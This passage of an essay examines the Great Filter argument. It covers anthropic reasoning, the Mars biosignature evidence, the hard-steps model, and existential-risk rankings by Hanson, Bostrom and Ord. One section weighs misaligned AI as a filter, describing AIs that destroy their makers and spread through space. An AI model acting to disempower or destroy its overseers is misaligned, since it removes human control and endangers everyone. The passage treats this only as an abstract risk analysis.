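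Xu and Shulman object that SIA, taken seriously, does not favour a late filter at all. A civilisation that spread across many galaxies could run computer simulations of people in our apparent situation. If it devoted even a small share of its resources to them, the simulated people might outnumber those on all the doomed planets by a trillion to one. SIA would then favour a universe where some civilisations do expand, and would imply that we are probably living in one of their simulations. It would imply little about late filters outside the simulation. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a quantitative study of civilisations that expand and keep the territory they take, likewise found that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations.

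This is not very reassuring. Simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one like ours, so most simulations might stop before their inhabitants expand. And if we assume that we are not simulated, Grace's argument applies again. Still, the SIA case for an ordinary late filter, one that stops unsimulated civilisations, requires accepting SIA and being nearly certain that nobody runs such simulations, and few people hold both views.

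### Evidence that could move the estimate

Discoveries about the early steps could change *s* without anthropic reasoning. Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars completely sterile. He argued that if life had started independently on two planets around one star, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the main obstacle. Life on Earth doesn't show whether life is common or rare, because every observer's home planet has life either way, but nothing guaranteed that Mars would have it too.

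Finding more complex life would be worse news, because it would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. If we found Martian bacteria, the filter could still be the step from simple to complex cells, which took about 1.8 billion years on Earth and seems to have happened only once. A fossil vertebrate would leave very few early candidates. For illustration, if finding independent microbes reduced *s* from 32% to 5%, the probability of a late filter, given a 1% prior, would be about 17% instead of 3%.

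The best candidate so far comes from Jezero crater on Mars, where NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a mudstone called Cheyava Falls. NASA announced in September 2025 that the sample contained a potential biosignature, a feature that life might have produced. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) ranked this among the strongest such claims from Mars but did not call it a detection of life. The rock has tiny "leopard spots" of minerals mixed with organic carbon. Microbes on Earth can leave similar patterns when they consume organic matter, but Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) says scientists could not rule out non-living chemistry.

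In *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (June 2026), Gohd reported hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the most robust set from the crater. Organic molecules can also form without life, and Inyama writes in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (2026) that scientists can settle where these came from only with samples returned to Earth. For now, the find should change *s* only slightly.

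Even a confirmed fossil on Mars might not be the bad news Bostrom had in mind. Impacts have knocked pieces of Mars loose and some have landed on Earth, so microbes may have travelled with them. If life on the two planets has a single origin, we would learn little from finding it on Mars about how easily life starts. A different set of genetic molecules would be good evidence of a separate origin, but rocks billions of years old may not preserve them.

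It would be more worrying if life could spread between stars. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* points out that one very unlikely origin could then seed billions of planets. The difficulty of starting life would no longer explain the silence, so the filter would have to lie in a later step, possibly one ahead of us. The paper also uses SIA-style reasoning to argue that we probably live in a universe where life spreads this way, which will persuade only people who accept that reasoning. Life could cross from Mars to Earth far more easily than between stars, so finding related life on Mars would be only weak evidence that interstellar transfer works.

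Researchers also dispute whether the steps after the origin of life were hard. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared roughly five billion years into the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. The time intelligence takes to evolve has no obvious connection to how long a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or two very improbable steps, because with three or more we should expect to have appeared very near the end of the Sun's lifetime. Later researchers have proposed more than two, which fits newer estimates that Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies.

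*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposed that there may have been no hard steps. It examined the five most popular candidates: life itself, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and Carter's model does predict roughly even spacing. But each step is thought improbable mainly because it apparently happened only once, and a step can look unique for other reasons. For example, other lineages may have taken it and died out.

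Mills and colleagues suggested that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each evolved after slow geological change had made conditions suitable. On their account, humans arrived late because the conditions we needed developed late. They offered this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and did not claim to have disproved his.

If they are right, one of the main reasons to expect a strong early filter becomes much weaker. The filter still might not lie ahead, because the windows themselves could be rare. For instance, if very few planets ever build up enough oxygen for animals, there is still an early filter, but it is geological rather than biological. The origin of life could also still be improbable enough to explain the silence by itself.

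## How do Hanson, Bostrom and Ord use the argument when they rank existential risks?

Nobody knows how hard the early steps were, so anyone who uses the Great Filter to set priorities has to start from a guess. In 1998, Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, because he thought people understood those steps least. If it lay ahead instead, he argued, people should search out every plausible way humanity could lose its future, such as nuclear war or ecological collapse, because at least one of them must be much more probable than it looks.

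In that case, he suggested, humanity might protect its ecosystems even if this substantially slowed economic growth, and be especially careful with physics experiments that could conceivably destroy the world. It might also give much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, which could allow a few people to outlast a disaster. He wanted more research first, to find out whether such sacrifices were necessary.

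The argument is a reason to worry more about disasters in general, but it doesn't rank them. Whether a precaution helps also depends on the kind of filter. A sealed habitat might help against a plague or a ruined climate, but not against a world government that permanently forbids expansion.

Hanson later took that second possibility more seriously. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, he writes that when an interviewer asked him to name the most likely future filter, he realised he had changed his mind and now worried about too much global coordination roughly as much as too little. He also now argued that intelligence would probably evolve again anyway. If so, refuges lose much of their value as a defence against the filter, though they would still matter a great deal to humans.

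Bostrom published a ranking in *Existential risks* (2002) but did not derive it from the filter. He described two ways of estimating humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to study each possible disaster, give it a probability, and subtract the total from one. The indirect way, which includes arguments from the Fermi paradox, uses general facts about the world and needs fewer guesses about future technology. Bostrom thought several past steps might be improbable enough to explain why we see no alien civilizations, so filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our prospects, though they might give "subtle hints".

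Bostrom's ranking covers "bangs", disasters that suddenly end intelligent life from Earth. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down, followed by a badly programmed superintelligence and then an engineered disease. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. He offered the order as a basis for discussion more than as a firm claim.

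Bostrom would have ranked superintelligence lower if he had been looking for filters, because his example was a machine that turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, and astronomers might notice engineering on that scale. He also wrote that his case for treating human-made dangers as the most serious rested on direct considerations, and he left open whether indirect evidence supported it too. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%. He added that even 1% would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake, so his case for acting didn't depend on a late filter.

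In the 2008 essay, Bostrom listed eight kinds of existential risk, including hostile superintelligence, but didn't rank them. He suggested that the most likely late filter is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers, and most of the risks on his list are of this type. He noted that people had thought of many of these risks only in recent decades, so there were probably others that nobody had thought of yet. He was also gloomier than Hanson about what anyone could do, writing that if the filter is ahead, "we must relinquish all hope of ever colonizing the galaxy".

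### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord used the direct method throughout. His book *The Precipice* (2020) takes its name from the present period, in which humanity has become able to destroy itself and has not yet learned to prevent it. These are his estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
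| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

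"Other human-made risks" covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, microbes brought back from other planets, and aliens.

Ord explained some of his reasoning in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He based his estimate of natural risks on how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, which is about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of ending the species each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in 540 million, so the risk must be far lower. Ord put it at around one in 10,000 per century.

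That record can't be used to estimate the risk from new weapons. Natural diseases evolve to kill their hosts only as far as that helps them spread, whereas a person designing a weapon might be trying to kill everyone. This is the main reason Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics so much higher than the risk from natural ones. He thought little of the risk came from scientists who make existing diseases somewhat worse to study them, because even an escaped strain would be very unlikely to kill everyone. For AI, he estimated a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, and he multiplied the two.

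None of these arguments uses the Great Silence, although Ord has co-written two papers about it, one with Sandberg and Drexler and one with Olson.

Ord cautioned that his figures show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the researcher MichaelA found even that surprisingly precise for events that have never happened. He was also unsure whether the AI figure included people deliberately misusing AI that does what they want. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that climate change had come to look less dangerous and nuclear war more so, again arguing from evidence about those risks themselves.

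Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk this century is alarming, but a risk of that size would make up very little of the filter. If five civilisations in six survive their most dangerous century, that century supplies 0.08 of the 22 orders of magnitude. The risk would have to stay at one in six for about 25 centuries to stop 99 civilisations in 100, which is two orders of magnitude. Someone who believed in a late filter at least that strong would therefore need to think that the risk this century is much higher than Ord's estimate, that the danger lasts much longer, or that something harmless usually keeps civilisations from spreading through space.

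### How belief in a late filter would change the ranking

Someone who becomes convinced that a strong late filter exists should give more weight to dangers that might stop nearly every civilization, even ones that had seemed unlikely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before considering the sky this person gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that some undiscovered technology destroys nearly every civilisation, 1 in 2,000 that nearly all civilisations permanently restrict expansion, and 1 in 10,000 that nuclear war stops nearly all of them. They think there is practically no chance that asteroids stop nearly all of them. If they then learn that exactly one of these is the filter, the probabilities become about 63% for the undiscovered technology, 31% for the restrictions and 6% for nuclear war.

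Asteroids fall in the ranking, though an impact is no less likely than before. Nuclear war rises a lot, as Hanson thought in 1998, but stays well behind the other two. The result depends almost entirely on the starting numbers, which nobody has a good way to measure.

Ord's table follows much the same pattern. Natural disasters are mostly at the bottom, and "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks are near the top. MichaelA was surprised that Ord rated these two categories about 33 and 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war or climate change, but someone reasoning from a late filter would be less surprised. The main disagreement is over the danger at the top of the table.

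### Misaligned AI

Misaligned AI is a poor candidate for the filter because, as Grace and Hanson noted in 2010, the AI would itself probably spread visibly through space. Gregory Lewis developed the point in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012; "UFAI" means unfriendly AI). He argued that the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead, the less likely they should consider unfriendly AI to be the main existential risk. Conversely, people who are confident that unfriendly AI is the main risk should think that most of the filter is behind us.

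The arithmetic is simple. Let *N* be the number of civilisations that reached our stage early enough for us to see the results. To keep the two outcomes apart, let *q* here count only civilisations that expand under their own control, and let *a* be the chance that a civilisation is replaced by an AI that expands. Since we see neither,

N × (q + a) cannot be much more than 1

If *N*, the number of civilisations that reached our stage, is a million, *a* can be no more than about one in a million. But if the early steps were so hard that *N* is about one, *a* could be 10% or 90% and the sky would look the same. Lewis gave a similar example, in which a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of getting safely through the arrival of superhuman AI.

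The silence is therefore reassuring about AI only to the extent that it is evidence of a late filter. Suppose someone starts with Ord's 10% estimate for an AI catastrophe and believes that a strong late filter would almost completely rule one out. Their estimate drops to 9.7% if they give the late filter a probability of 3%, as in an earlier example, and to 5% if they give it 50%. But as a commenter on Lewis's post noted, a late filter that isn't AI suggests that some unidentified danger is much more likely to stop us than AI is.

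*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* draws the stronger conclusion that there is no good reason to worry about AI that consumes resources without limit. It argues that, unless humanity is unique, something must stop civilisations from growing much further. This argument fails if civilisations like ours are extremely rare, and how common they are is the point in dispute.

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that AI is the Great Filter. He suggested that civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they can live securely on more than one planet, and that they typically last less than 200 years as a result. This could explain why radio surveys have found nothing, but not why we see no sign of the AIs themselves. For the proposal to work, nearly all the AIs would have to destroy their makers and then stay put or break down, perhaps because an AI-run war ruined the machines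 as well.

AI would be a much weaker filter if even a few of the AIs that destroy their civilisations went on to spread. If AI destroys 99% of civilisations but one in ten of those AIs spreads, about 11% of civilisations still lead to something visible, so the filter cuts the number by a factor of about 9 instead of 100.

AIs might also be spreading too fast for us to see them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, something crossing the whole galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure. In the discussion below Lewis's post, one commenter argued that this removes the conflict, since nobody lives to observe a region that such an AI has already taken. Another replied that if such expansion were common, most civilisations that see an empty sky would have appeared much earlier, before the space filled up. It seems right to consider when we exist as well as what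 we see, because the AIs' speed would explain why we see none approaching but not why Earth has remained free for so long.

### Does a higher risk justify more effort?

Hanson wrote in 1998 that the larger the remaining filter, the more carefully humanity should try to avoid disaster. Carl Shulman challenged this in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He began with a story used by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to find him. He argued that if almost every civilisation fails, almost none adopts a strategy that works, so our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it will fail.

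Other civilisations have probably tried whatever strategy we choose, so their failure is evidence against it, even though our choice doesn't cause it to fail. A doctor should likewise doubt a drug that thousands of patients have taken without recovering. If one civilisation in a million gets through the filter and one in ten tries a given strategy, at most one in 100,000 of those that try it can succeed. For a strategy to offer even odds, no more than one civilisation in 500,000 could have adopted it.

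Hanson's precautions look weak by this standard, because many worried civilisations would presumably try protecting ecosystems and building shelters. According to Shulman, knowing about the Great Filter doesn't help either, because that knowledge is probably common too. He thought we would need a very good strategy that we could adopt only through some bizarre fluke. That favours unusual strategies, but nobody knows what other civilisations have tried, and a strategy can be unusual because it is bad.

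Shulman allowed that a strategy might improve our chances even if we remained almost certain to fail. His argument applies only if there is a strong late filter, and we don't know that there is. Suppose a precaution raises our chance of survival by one percentage point if there is no such filter, and by one in 100,000 if there is. Someone who gives the filter a 10% probability should still expect a gain of about 0.9 percentage points, nearly all of it from the case in which there is no filter.

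The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Even if effort works, surviving this century is worth less if the next century is just as dangerous. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk *r* every century, and each century it survives has value *v*. If it survives this one, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

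(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is one in six or one in 1,000, because the level of risk cancels out. A cut of one percentage point is worth a century if the risk is one in 100, but only 0.06 of a century if it is one in six. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, a proportional cut is also worth less when the risk is high, because humanity is then unlikely to reach them.

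The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either fail or bring the risk down. If surviving this century permanently reduced the risk to one in 10,000 per century, about the level he gives for natural disasters, survival would give humanity an expected future of about 10,000 centuries. Cutting a one-in-six risk this century by a tenth would then add about 167 expected centuries. The long-term case for effort therefore depends on whether the risk would fall after this century. Ord's argument that the danger cannot last doesn't establish that, since the danger could also end with our extinction.

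What a late filter implies for priorities depends on how severe the danger is and how long it lasts. If civilisations nearly always fail at one short stage, the few that pass it may be safe afterwards, so getting through would be extremely valuable. But Shulman's objection applies again, because hardly any civilisations get through. If the filter is a moderate danger that persists for thousands of years, Thorstad's objection applies for as long as the danger lasts.

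Protecting people alive now is a reason for effort that doesn't depend on these later centuries. There are about eight billion of them, so a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a disaster that would soon kill everyone saves 80 million lives on average. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary government cost-benefit analysis, which counts mainly the interests of living citizens, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

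This case leads to a different ranking than a late filter suggests. A ban on space settlement that began in 2400 could be a perfect filter, yet it would harm nobody alive today. Nuclear war would rank higher, because it could kill billions of people even if the survivors eventually rebuilt everything.
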